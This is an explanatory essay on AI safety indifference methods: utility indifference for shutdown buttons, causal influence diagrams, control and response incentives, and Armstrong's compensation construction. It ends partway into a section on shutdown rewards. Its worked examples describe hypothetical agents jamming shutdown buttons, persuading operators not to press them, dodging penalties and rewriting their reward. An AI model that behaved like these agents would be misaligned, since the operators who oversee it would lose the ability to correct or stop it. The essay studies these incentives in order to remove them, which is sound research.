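# How to make an agent indifferent to, or blind about, chosen variables

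## What it means for an agent not to optimise over a variable

Indifference methods are ways of designing an artificial agent that pursues a goal but gains nothing by influencing a chosen part of the world. That part, the protected variable, may be a shutdown button, a user's tastes, the price of an asset or the mechanism that computes the agent's reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call it "delicate state", meaning that it is hard to specify what one wants for it and that deliberate action can easily damage it.

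The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to detonate explosives to destroy it if it turns on its makers. A capable AI would try to interfere with the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's goal so that it values an explosion exactly as much as no explosion, while leaving the rest of the goal unchanged. The AI would then have no reason to spend effort on the detonator. Most later work uses a shutdown button instead of explosives.

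### The shutdown button

In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions based on what it has observed. Its policy is a rule that takes the history of observations and actions so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. A utility function assigns a number to every complete course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. A policy's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each course of events is if the agent follows that policy. A maximiser follows a policy with the highest expected utility. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, usually write of a reward function, which plays the same role here.

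Suppose a maximiser runs a paperclip factory and its utility is the number of clips made today. It will make 100 if it runs all day and none if the operators press the shutdown button in the morning, which they do with probability 0.3. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 0.7 × 100 = 70 clips. If it jams the button, it loses the time needed to make 5 clips but can't be shut down, so it makes 95. It therefore jams the button, even though its goal doesn't mention survival. Arbital's article *Utility indifference* explains that such an agent resists being switched off because it expects fewer paperclips if that happens. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists self-preservation among the instrumental goals, which help with almost any final goal.

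Words such as "reason", "motive" and "incentive" refer here only to differences in expected utility. The factory agent will give up any number of clips below 30 to guarantee that the button stays unpressed. Assigning a value to shutdown does not necessarily remove this incentive, and too high a value creates the opposite one. If shutdown gave the agent 150 clips' worth of utility, it would do best to press the button itself, or to alarm the operators until they pressed it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove that below some value the agent will make sacrifices to prevent a press, and above some value it will make sacrifices to cause one. Utility indifference adds a compensating term to the goal so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed.

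### Five properties that are easy to confuse

"Not optimising over" a variable can mean several things, and an example from Farquhar and colleagues helps to distinguish them. An agent is on its way to an ice-cream. If it takes the long path, the ice-cream melts before it arrives and the reward is 1. The short path has a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary maximiser would push the person into the river to get through. The protected variable is the person's position.

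*Not influencing* the variable would mean that nothing the agent does changes it. For many variables, no useful system can manage this. In a simulated recommender system that the same researchers studied, users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations shifted their preferences.

*Keeping a variable constant* is different from not optimising over it, and sometimes worse. An agent with that goal must also counteract changes it didn't cause. It would have a reason to stop a person from going for a swim, and a recommender built this way would have a reason to stop its users from changing their minds.

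Indifference methods aim to give the agent *no reason to influence* the variable. Farquhar and colleagues score each of the agent's plans as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did. Under this scoring, barging into the person doesn't clear the path, so the agent goes the long way round. It might still knock somebody over by accident, but it never gains by doing so.

An agent that doesn't try to influence a variable may still react to it. If the person falls into the river for some unrelated reason, the ice-cream agent notices and takes the short path. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) therefore distinguishes control incentives from response incentives. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could gain by influencing that variable on the way to its goal, and a response incentive if every optimal policy makes its decision depend on the variable.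 A shutdown button works only if the agent reacts to it, so a designer usually wants a response incentive there without a control incentive. In an admissions system, a response incentive on an applicant's race is itself the danger.

Last, an agent may hold *a false belief* about the variable. In a 2010 discussion thread, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, one participant suggested leaving the AI's goal alone and editing its beliefs so that it assigned probability zero to a detonation. Such an agent would make the same choices as an indifferent agent. A reply objected that it would believe impossible things, that it may work out that somebody tampered with its beliefs, and that if the event does happen, it will be in a world it had ruled out. An indifferent agent can accurately predict that its button will be pressed and still do nothing about it.

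### Conditioning, intervening and counterfactuals

Scoring a plan "as if the person stayed on the path" requires working out what follows from a variable having a certain value. There are two ways to do this, and they can give very different answers.

The stock example is a barometer. Suppose air pressure is low on 20 days in 100, and the barometer reads low on exactly those days. Storms come on 15 of those 20 days and on 4 of the other 80. Somebody who *sees* a low reading should put the chance of a storm at 15 in 20, or 75%. This is conditioning, which means keeping only the cases in which the variable has the given value, along with everything that value reveals about its causes. Somebody who *pushes* the needle to "low" has learned nothing about the air and should stay at the overall rate of 19%. *Doing after seeing* (2005) explains that the reading and the weather go together only because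 atmospheric pressure causes both, and moving the needle does not change the pressure. People readily grasp this difference. Waldmann and Hagmayer's *Seeing Versus Doing* reports four learning experiments in which participants predicted differently depending on whether they thought an event had merely occurred or somebody had brought it about.

Pushing the needle is an intervention, written do(X=x). In a causal model, each variable has a function that computes it from its direct causes and background randomness. The intervention replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged, so X still has its effects but its value is no longer evidence about its causes.

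Now suppose an agent is rewarded for having few storms on days when the barometer reads high. Storms occur on 4 of 80 such days, or 5%. The agent can reduce this rate to zero without changing the weather by wiring the needle to drop whenever a storm begins, which removes every stormy day from the count. This is called managing the news. Soares and colleagues show that an early form of utility indifference has the same flaw. It values actions by conditioning on the button not being pressed, so the agent gains by arranging for a press whenever things turn out badly. Under an intervention, the wiring would be useless because the needle stays where the designer puts it and the storms stay in the count. But the agent then plans for a world in which the variable no longer depends on its causes, and Arbital records a suspicion that it may misjudge the real world, where the correlations still hold.

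A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. We evaluate it by keeping the random background factors as they were in the actual case, changing that one thing, and working out the consequences again. If a barometer read low on a stormy Tuesday, the storm would still have happened had the needle been forced to "high". Some methods nest one counterfactual inside another. Everitt and colleagues consider how many clicks a post would get from a user if the user held the opinions that a different post would have given them. Nobody can observe this directly, but we can calculate it from a causal model, and it isolates the part of a post's effect that runs through the user's opinions.

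### Three aims, and events that an agent can rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, distinguish three purposes for which designers have wanted indifference, and illustrate them with a robot at a concert venue. At the door, the robot hands out wristbands marking guests as old enough to drink. Later, at the bar, it gets a reward of 1 for each drink served to somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink served to somebody without one. Half the guests are under age, and judging a guest's age by looks gives the right answer two times in three. The robot loses 1 each time it asks for identification. Humans check 1% of the guests it has not asked, and correct and penalise any mistake. If the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, its expected reward is about 0.50 per guest. If it gives one to everybody, its expected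 reward is 0.99, so it gives one to everybody.

An *event-dependent reward* fits this case best, because serving a drink should earn reward only if the guest has a wristband, yet the robot should have no motive to change who gets one. *Effective disbelief* means that the agent behaves as though some event could never happen. A robot that disbelieved in a missed human check would act as though someone will verify every guest's age, and would hand out wristbands honestly. The remaining aim is a *seamless transition*, in which an agent pursues one goal until a set time and another afterwards, and acts before the change as if it did not expect it. Without special care, the agent would spend the first period preparing for the second or trying to prevent it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traces such manipulation to a conflict between an agent's current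 values and those it is due to acquire.

Whether a method achieves these aims often depends on whether the agent can change the event's probability. An event is *unriggable* if, after any history, its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. An example is a fair coin landing heads when the agent cannot influence the toss. Any other event is *riggable*, such as the press of a button that the agent can jam.

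Effective disbelief shows why this matters. Take an agent that receives a constant c whenever event Z happens and its normal reward otherwise. The value of a policy is then

P(Z) × c + (1 − P(Z)) × V,

where V is what the policy would be worth if Z were impossible. When Z is unriggable, P(Z) is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest V wins, and the agent acts exactly as if it thought Z impossible. It needs no false belief for that. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare a gambler who is sure that a coin will land tails with one whose winnings do not matter if it lands heads: both will bet on tails at any odds. When Z is riggable the equivalence fails, because the agent can also profit by moving P(Z).

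Unriggability is weaker than it sounds. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white at chess, with a reward if white wins, or black, with a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two rewards. The chance that the reward will be for a white win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process that sets the goal is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Much like the agent that rewired the barometer, it leaves the probability of each reward unchanged but changes which colour it plays under each reward.

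The same researchers call a process *uninfluenceable*, a stricter property, if the goal depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not alter. Their example is a child who will adopt the career recommended by whichever parent they ask first. If the parents are certain to agree, asking only tells the child what the career will be. If each parent answers "banker" or "doctor" by an independent coin flip, each career has a probability of one half whichever parent the child asks, but the choice of parent determines the career whenever the two would disagree.

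### Why designers do not simply forbid the behaviour

Designers could instead penalise specific ways of influencing the variable, but the agent would still have a reason to look for others. Suppose they fine the factory agent 50 clips for jamming its button. Jamming then brings 95 − 50 = 45 clips, less than the 70 it gets by leaving the button alone. But keeping the button unpressed is still worth 30 clips to the agent, so if it can talk the operators out of pressing by giving up 10 clips, it expects 90. If the designers then penalise deception too, the agent does best to find a way of influencing the operators that does not meet their definition of deception.

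Soares and colleagues think programmers have already made a mistake if they build a machine that searches for ways around them, even if this search fails. They compare this mistake to fixing a bread-burning toaster by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They advise building a system in which the motive to search never arises.

The argument is strongest for a capable agent in a setting too complex for anyone to list every workaround. Penalties do work in a small, closed world. Farquhar and colleagues grant that a reward of −11 for barging would keep the ice-cream agent on the long path, since barging and then taking the short path would total −1, compared with 1 for the long path. But they object that nobody knows how to write the corresponding penalty for a user's political opinions. Indifference doesn't require designers to rank opinions as better or worse, and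 Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that designers can apply it to a reward too complex for them to understand.

A participant in the 2010 thread doubted that last advantage, arguing that making an AI indifferent requires being able to read and edit its utility function, and anyone who can do that could just check what it favours. The reply was that knowing a utility function is far easier than knowing which outcomes maximising it would lead to. That is right for an agent with an explicit goal in a known place in its code. It helps much less with a neural network whose goals formed in training, because there may be no separate utility function to edit.

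### What indifference does not provide

An indifferent agent will not give up even one paperclip to prevent its button from being pressed or to keep the button working. If it notices a loose wire behind the panel, it has no reason to repair or report it, because either would take time it could spend making paperclips. Soares and colleagues think a "corrigible" agent, one that tolerates or assists correction by its makers, should also tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least tell somebody. Utility indifference does not create this tendency, and Armstrong and O'Rourke name active assistance as a goal for research beyond indifference.

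An agent can also harm the protected variable without having an incentive to change it. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the variable is what Farquhar and colleagues call *stable*. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Proving stability is an open problem. User preferences in the recommender simulation are not stable, since they drift whatever the system's incentives.

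The designer first has to find the incentive, usually with a causal influence diagram, which is a graph of what affects what. They then choose a construction that removes the incentive and train a working system to implement it. They must also check that the indifference lasts when the agent learns, rewrites itself or builds other agents. The final tests must give the agent an easy and effective way to influence the variable, because an agent that can't influence it will leave it alone whatever its goal.

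## Finding the incentive with a causal diagram

In a small system, designers could find an incentive by calculating the best policy and looking at what it does, but for most real systems nobody knows the exact probabilities. A causal influence diagram can be drawn without them. It shows which variables affect which, what the agent observes and what earns it reward, and this structure is often enough to rule an incentive out. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make choices, and Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine learning system will do if it becomes good at maximising its objective.

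In this example, a recommender earns one point for each click and can change what its users like. The protected variable is what a user likes after seeing the feed.

### Drawing the diagram

For each user, the recommender picks one feed of 100 posts, about cooking, sport or politics. This choice is the decision node, which modellers usually draw as a square. The number of clicks is the utility node, a diamond. The remaining variables are chance nodes, usually circles. There are three of them here: the user's original tastes, the click history from earlier visits, and the user's later tastes. The arrows are:

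- original tastes → click history, since people clicked on what they liked
- click history → feed, since the recommender sees the history before it chooses
- original tastes → later tastes, since tastes mostly persist
- feed → later tastes, since some people come to like what they see
- feed → clicks and later tastes → clicks, since a click depends on both the post and the person

An arrow into the decision node is an information link, which modellers draw as a dotted line. It shows that the variable's value is available to the agent when it chooses, though the agent may not use it. No link runs from original tastes to the feed, so the recommender can get information about them only through the click history.

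*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives a test for the other arrows. A directed path, meaning a chain of arrows that all point the same way, should run from X to Y if and only if changing X from outside could affect Y. Modellers can often leave out a variable that sits in the middle of a chain, but leaving out a common cause is riskier. Without original tastes, for example, nothing in the diagram would explain why the click history helps to predict later clicks.

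### The model behind the graph

The diagram contains no numbers. A structural causal influence model adds them, with a probability distribution over background variables and a function for every node except the decision node. Each node has its own background variable, independent of the others, which stands for everything the modeller left out. The agent's policy supplies the missing function. With a policy filled in, the model is an ordinary causal model, which one can use to calculate interventions and counterfactuals. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes.

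Suppose half the users start as cooking fans and half as sport fans, and the click history reveals which. Cooking and sport feeds leave tastes alone. A politics feed turns 60% of cooking fans and 20% of sport fans into politics fans, and a background variable determines which people change. Politics fans click on 80 of 100 politics posts. Cooking and sport fans click on 40 of 100 posts about their own subject. Everybody clicks on 10 of 100 posts about anything else. The expected clicks are then:

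| User's original tastes | Cooking feed | Sport feed | Politics feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 40 | 10 | 52 |
| Sport | 10 | 40 | 24 |

The 52 comes from 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10. The best policy gives politics to cooking fans and sport to sport fans. It earns 46 clicks per user on average and turns 30% of all users into politics fans.

### Where a control incentive can arise

We can use a nested counterfactual to find how many of the 52 clicks depend on changing people's tastes. We keep the politics feed but give each cooking fan the tastes they would have had after a cooking feed. They then click on only 10 posts, so the other 42 clicks come from the change in tastes.

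The formal definition generalises this comparison. Let U be total utility, o what the agent has observed, and X_d the value that X would have taken if the decision had been d. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some possible observation o and some alternative decision d give

E[U with X set to X_d | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Everything other than X and the variables it affects still follows from the actual decision. A difference in either direction satisfies the definition. If sport fans kept their sport feed but had the tastes that a politics feed would have given them, they would click on 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 posts instead of 40. The recommender therefore also has a control incentive on the tastes of sport fans, but it gains by leaving those tastes as they are.

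A diagram with one decision admits a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Later tastes meet this condition through the path feed → later tastes → clicks, but original tastes do not, because the feed cannot change them.

The "only if" half makes the test *sound*, meaning that it never misses an incentive in a correctly drawn graph. If no path runs from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent does. If no path runs from X to a utility node, changing X does not affect utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal, for any policy and any numbers. The "if" half makes the test *complete*. Whenever a path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, one can choose functions that carry the decision's effect along it, producing a model that has the incentive. Therefore, no test based only on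 the graph could rule out more cases.

An agent can lack the incentive even when the diagram contains the path. Suppose the politics feed could only turn some cooking fans into baking fans, who click exactly as cooking fans do. The feed would still affect tastes, and the difference between cooking and sport fans would still affect clicks, so the path would remain. But the recommender could not gain any clicks by changing tastes. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, acknowledge that their graphical tests can overestimate incentives in this way. They expect such exceptions to be rare, by analogy with a proof that variables connected in a causal graph are statistically dependent under almost all probability distributions. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so the incentive may be too small to matter.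 The theory assumes a perfectly rational agent, and a weak learner may never discover the manipulation that would increase its reward.

Designers can use the test to compare proposals before building them. For example, rewarding the recommender for the clicks a user would make if their tastes had not changed removes the arrow from later tastes to reward. *MONA* (2025) applies the same path test to agents trained to look only one step ahead.

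An older concept, *value of control*, covers variables that an agent would benefit from controlling, whether or not it can. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, object that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately. The narrower definition is better for predicting behaviour, but value of control is a useful second check when the modeller may have missed a way for the agent to influence a variable. For example, the recommender would benefit from choosing its users' original tastes, and it might come close to doing so if it found a way to recruit different users. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention a Super Mario game in which the right sequence of moves makes the console run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use this to rewrite its reward, but a diagram of the game as its designers understood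 it would not show that path.

Neither concept covers side effects, so Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines a separate "impact incentive" that includes them.

### Response incentives and fairness

An agent has a response incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, setting that variable by hand would change the decision in at least some circumstances. If we gave a cooking fan a sport fan's original tastes, the click history would change and the feed would switch from politics to sport. The recommender therefore has a response incentive on original tastes, although it never observes them directly.

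The graphical test begins by deleting every information link that carries nothing useful. An observation is useful, or *requisite*, if it can give the agent information about a utility node the agent can affect, beyond what the agent's decision and other observations provide. To check this, one follows paths between the observation and that utility node, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Information passes through an intermediate variable or a common cause unless the agent knows that variable's value. It passes through a common effect only if the agent knows the value of that effect or of something the effect influences.

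The click history passes this check because original tastes, which the recommender does not observe, affect both the history and later tastes. Suppose the recommender also observes a "favourite topic" label computed from the click history alone. The label can add no information about clicks, because its only path to them runs through the history, which the recommender already observes. We therefore delete the label's link to the decision. After this pruning, the diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if a directed path still runs from X to the decision.

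Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that predicts applicants' university grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, which affects the student's education and, in turn, their grades. Gender affects none of these. The test therefore removes the link from gender to the prediction as useless and keeps the link from high school. The resulting diagram admits a response incentive on race, even though race is not an input to the system, but not on gender.

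This matters for *counterfactual fairness*, a standard proposed by Matt Kusner and co-authors. It requires that an applicant would have had the same chance of each decision if their race or another sensitive attribute had been different, after tracing the effects of that difference through the causal model. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this standard if and only if the sensitive attribute has a response incentive. Better training then makes the problem worse, because every policy with maximum accuracy is unfair.

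Without a response incentive, at least one optimal policy is fair, but a trained system may have learned a different one. It could treat men and women differently without losing accuracy, or do so because its training was imperfect. An auditor who finds no response incentive still has to test the system itself.

### Withholding the information

One way to keep an agent from acting on a variable is to hide it, which means deleting an information link in the diagram. This works for the grade predictor if the designers withhold the high school, since no useful path from race then remains. But the predictor loses information about grades. Knowing race would also still help the predictor, so a new input that correlates with race could bring the unfairness back.

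Hiding an observation helps much less when the worry is manipulation, and can even make the manipulation worse. Suppose the designers hide the click history, so the recommender must choose one feed for everybody. A cooking feed would earn (40 + 10)/2 = 25 clicks on average, a sport feed would also earn 25, and a politics feed would earn (52 + 24)/2 = 38, so the recommender shows everybody politics. It no longer responds to original tastes, but it turns 40% of users into politics fans, up from 30%, because sport fans now get the politics feed too.

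The control-incentive test predicts that deleting an information link won't remove the agent's motive to manipulate. The relevant path starts at the decision, and information links end there, so deleting one can't break the path. Whether the agent then manipulates more or less depends on the specific probabilities and payoffs.

Blinding also often fails to stop the agent from responding to the hidden variable, because the agent can infer it from a proxy. Suppose the recommender still sees when people open the app, and 80% of sport fans but only 20% of cooking fans open it in the evening. In the evening, a sport feed earns 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 clicks and a politics feed earns 29.6. During the day, a politics feed earns 46.4 and a cooking feed earns 34. The best policy is therefore to show sport in the evening and politics during the day, which earns an average of 40.2 clicks. The response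 incentive on original tastes has returned through the path original tastes → time of visit → feed.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends how much a person should eat. The system can't observe physical activity but can partly infer it from a step counter. They suggest adding an imaginary information link from the hidden variable to the agent's decision and asking whether the extra observation would be useful. If so, the agent may infer the variable from whatever evidence it has, or find a way to observe it.

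Whether a clue serves as a proxy also depends on the objective. In a well-known case, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a higher proportion of male than female applicants, largely because women applied to more competitive departments. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues compare two imaginary universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. One uses it to fill each department with the right number of students. The other covertly wants a particular gender balance and uses it to guess gender. The causal route from gender to admission is the same in both, but only the second university would gain from knowing an applicant's gender. An outsider may not know which objective a university has, but the developers of a machine learning system know what they trained it to maximise.

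### When the graph is wrong

All these conclusions depend on the diagram's arrows, and data about the system's ordinary behaviour may not be enough to determine which arrows are correct. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of diagrams. The diagrams in each pair give identical probabilities under every policy but different incentives.

In one pair of diagrams, the decision affects X in both, but X affects utility in only one. The same ambiguity could arise with the recommender if a politics feed converted everybody and other feeds converted nobody. The feed and the original tastes would then completely determine later tastes. A modeller could draw an arrow from later tastes to clicks, or leave it out and make clicks depend directly on the feed and original tastes. Both diagrams would fit any amount of click data, but only the one with the arrow from later tastes shows a control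 incentive on them. Telling the diagrams apart would require changing people's tastes without changing their feed.

The other pair differs in the direction of one arrow. Original tastes and click history match perfectly in the example, so an arrow from history to tastes would fit the data equally well. But then no path would lead from original tastes to the feed, so the diagram would no longer show a response incentive. All four diagrams count as "causal" influence diagrams under older definitions, because those definitions mainly constrain what happens downstream of the decision.

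Modellers can also miss an arrow because they forget that people react to the system. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues consider a system that answers questions about the future and earns reward for accuracy. If it learns only from answers that somebody recorded independently, no arrow runs from its prediction to the outcome. But there is an arrow if it predicts share prices online and traders act on its predictions before the price that determines its reward is known. The system could then earn full reward by predicting that a company will collapse, if enough people believe it.

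For a typical system, the diagram should describe the conditions of training. Once training has ended, the system receives no more reward and acts as though it were still maximising the reward it had in training. A predictor trained on independent records, for example, will go on behaving as if its answers had no effect, even where they do. A separate diagram of deployment is useful for finding harmful side effects.

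Drawing a variable too coarsely can also hide incentives. In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, actions affect a single "state" node, and the state determines the reward. The test finds a control incentive on the state, as expected, because the agent's job is to change the state. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues split off the part of the state that stores the reward function, which reveals a path from action to reward function to reward, so the agent could gain by rewriting its reward function. Similarly, a single "user" node in the recommender's diagram would combine the person's tastes with details such as whether they have scrolled down, and the designers would learn very little from a control incentive on that node.

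The main theorems cover only diagrams with one decision, but a real recommender chooses feeds every day. A modeller can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, or assume a fixed rule for later days and turn the later feeds into chance nodes. With several separate decisions, there is no complete graphical test even for which observations are useful. Carey shows that an observation can be useful in many graphs where the strongest existing test fails to rule this out, but describes the result as only a step towards a full criterion. Diagrams are also poorly suited to cases where arrows appear or vanish depending on earlier events.

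*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes obtaining the graph by experiment. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right, then moves that way with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left finds it with probability 0.3. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start choosing left. The paper's algorithms use many such experiments to work out which variables are decisions and which are objectives.

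A frozen recommender would fail this test, because it would keep showing politics to cooking fans even after politics had stopped changing anyone's tastes. If it were retrained under the new conditions, it would switch to cooking, which earns 40 clicks compared with 10 for politics. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the agent is often the system together with the process that trained it. To use the method, experimenters must be able to set and measure every relevant variable, including how the variables depend on each other, which is most feasible in software simulations.

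### Incentives and intentions

A control incentive shows what optimal policies could gain from influencing, but not why a particular system acted as it did. To address this, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance intends to get the money, because he would not set the fire if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend to destroy the neighbour's car that burns with it, because he would still set the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

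Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical test for a control incentive is also the test for intention. An agent can intend an outcome of X only if a directed path runs from its decision through X to utility, and every graph with such a path has at least one model in which the agent does intend an outcome of X. Showing that no such path exists therefore rules out both the incentive and the intention.

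The two can still differ in a particular model, as they do in the recommender's. Suppose the same 60% of cooking fans were guaranteed to become politics fans even if they saw a cooking feed. That feed would earn 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22 clicks, far less than 52. The change in tastes increases clicks only when users see a politics feed, so by this definition the recommender intends the clicks but not the change. If it earned its clicks the next day, from a politics feed that everyone would see anyway, it would intend the change. Designers who want to protect users' tastes should therefore rely on the control incentive, which exists in both cases.

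Intention also depends on the agent's own causal model of the world. Ward and colleagues discuss a man who plans to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. In the man's causal model, the pedestrian and the uncle are separate people, so he did not intend this death. Because an AI system's causal model is hard to read, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version of the definition, which tests whether the system changes what it does when an outcome is guaranteed.

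They applied it to earlier experiments with an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When experimenters put a coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The results for GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, were harder to interpret. The model translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, this result means the model had intended to teach the user, but the added sentence also named the explosive, which may have changed what the model recognised or which of its goals took priority.

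### Diagrams for language-model agents

A language-model agent can take so many kinds of action that drawing a diagram by hand for every task is impractical. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have the model draw its own. The model receives the task and the list of available actions, adds nodes and arrows through a software library, and gets the finished diagram back as text in its prompt. At each step it can revise the diagram based on what has happened.

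The method made several models more cautious. On 4,050 tests involving risky code, an agent based on GPT-4o refused 47% of the time, compared with 31% under an existing safety prompt and 18% under a basic prompt. Attacks succeeded in 42% of cases, compared with 54% and 70% under those two prompts. On a set of phone tasks, some agents completed up to 14% fewer harmless tasks, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages.

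These results support the diagrams as an aid to reasoning, but they are weak evidence that the diagrams are correct. The automatic check looks for structural faults such as cycles and disconnected parts, so it can miss an absent or reversed arrow. In Hahm and colleagues' coding example, the utility nodes are helpfulness and safety, the goals the agent is supposed to have. If its training rewarded something else, a path test on this diagram would find the incentives of an agent with the intended goals, not those of the actual agent.

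According to *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026), AI agents may help prepare data, choose algorithms and explain results in causal modelling, but their suggestions should not become arrows or constraints without the user's approval. A similar rule would suit incentive analysis. A language model could list ways a feed might affect its users, and the designers could then test each by experiment before relying on the absence of a path.

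## Compensating the agent so that an event makes no difference to it

When a diagram shows that an agent could gain by preventing a shutdown, designers can use utility indifference to compensate the agent for any utility it would lose by being shut down. According to Arbital, Armstrong's 2010 report made the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility but did not solve the problem.

The right amount of compensation is hard to set. Armstrong points out that designers could give the AI's destruction the same utility as a successful rebellion, so that it would have no reason to seize the detonator before rebelling. But they would need to know how much utility the AI assigns to rebelling, and if they knew that, they could set it to zero instead. Armstrong's construction calculates the compensation from the AI's own utility function, without anyone needing to understand that function.

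### Armstrong's construction

The construction needs a random event X with two outcomes, 1 and 0. In Armstrong's 2015 version, pressing the shutdown button sends a signal along a wire to a random device, which either lets the signal through (X=1) or blocks it (X=0). The designers can make blocking as rare as they like, so the button still works in practice. They only have to define this device for the AI, which is simpler than defining what counts as pressing a button.

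The next step is to sort all possible worlds, meaning complete courses of events, into groups. Two worlds belong to the same group E if they have the same history up to X. Each group has two halves: E1, where X=1, and E0, where X=0. Let U(E1) and U(E0) be the average utility in each half, weighted by probability. The new utility function v equals the old one, u, everywhere except in E1, where

v(w) = u(w) − U(E1) + U(E0) for every world w.

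Suppose the operators have just pressed the button on the factory agent, which makes 100 clips if it runs all day. If the device blocks the signal, the agent makes 100 clips, so U(E0) = 100. If the signal gets through, the agent has an even chance of finishing the batch in the machine, which yields 10 clips, or making none, so U(E1) = 5. The shift is therefore 95, which raises the values of the two shutdown worlds to 105 and 95. Shutdown is now worth 100 on average, the same as carrying on, but the agent still prefers finishing the batch to leaving it.

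The proof of indifference is short. The shift raises or lowers the average in E1 until it equals U(E0), and the average in E0 was U(E0) already. If X=1 has probability p, the agent expects

p × U(E0) + (1 − p) × U(E0) = U(E0)

from the group, whatever p is. Nothing the agent learns before X can upset this balance. The worlds in a group look identical until then, so any observation rules out either the whole group or none of it. For the factory agent, leaving the button alone is now worth 100 clips whether or not the operators press it. Jamming the button is still worth 95, so the agent leaves it alone.

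Armstrong wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement, or at least a coin toss in a chaotic environment, partly because p must stay constant whatever the agent does or finds out. He also wanted to avoid dividing by zero. Calculating the average U(E0) involves dividing by the probability of the worlds where X=0. If the agent works out in advance that the device cannot block the signal, this probability is zero and the compensation is undefined. A capable AI might be able to predict an ordinary coin toss, but not a quantum measurement.

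A constant p also makes the method more practical. Nobody could sort every possible world by its exact history, but Armstrong proves that designers can combine groups of worlds, calculate a single shift for all of them, and refine it later. This also lets designers check a rough version of the utility function by confirming that, for any set of histories they can describe, the average utility is the same for X=1 as for X=0.

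The resulting agent acts as if X=1 could never happen, although it knows that X=1 is almost certain. If the designers instead gave the X=0 worlds the value of the X=1 worlds, the agent would act as if the shutdown signal always got through. Armstrong's 2015 paper also applies the idea to an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions but might word its answers to manipulate people. The answers pass through a device that has a tiny chance of erasing them, and worlds where somebody reads an answer get the value of worlds where the device erased it. The oracle then gains nothing from an answer's effect on its readers.

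Soares and colleagues object that such an agent will accept bad gambles. Suppose the device lets the signal through 999 times in 1,000. After the operators press the button, somebody offers the agent a bet: it wins 10 clips if the device blocks the signal and loses 1,000 from the warehouse if the signal gets through. On average the agent would lose about 999 clips. But the compensation for X=1 rises by 1,010, which covers the loss and adds the 10 clips the agent would have won if the signal had been blocked. The agent therefore values the bet at 10 clips and accepts.

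### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

Soares and colleagues study the problem in a three-step model. The agent takes a first action, a1. It then observes whether the programmers press the button. Finally, it takes a second action, such as shutting down or carrying on. For each first action, the agent assigns a probability to each possible observation.

The programmers have two utility functions. U_N, for normal operation, is their first attempt at writing down their goals, and they don't fully trust it. U_S rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into one function U that meets five conditions:

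1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious combination gives the agent U_N if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the factory agent can leave the button alone, jam it, or alarm the operators so that they will probably press it. Either of the last two takes as long as making 5 clips.

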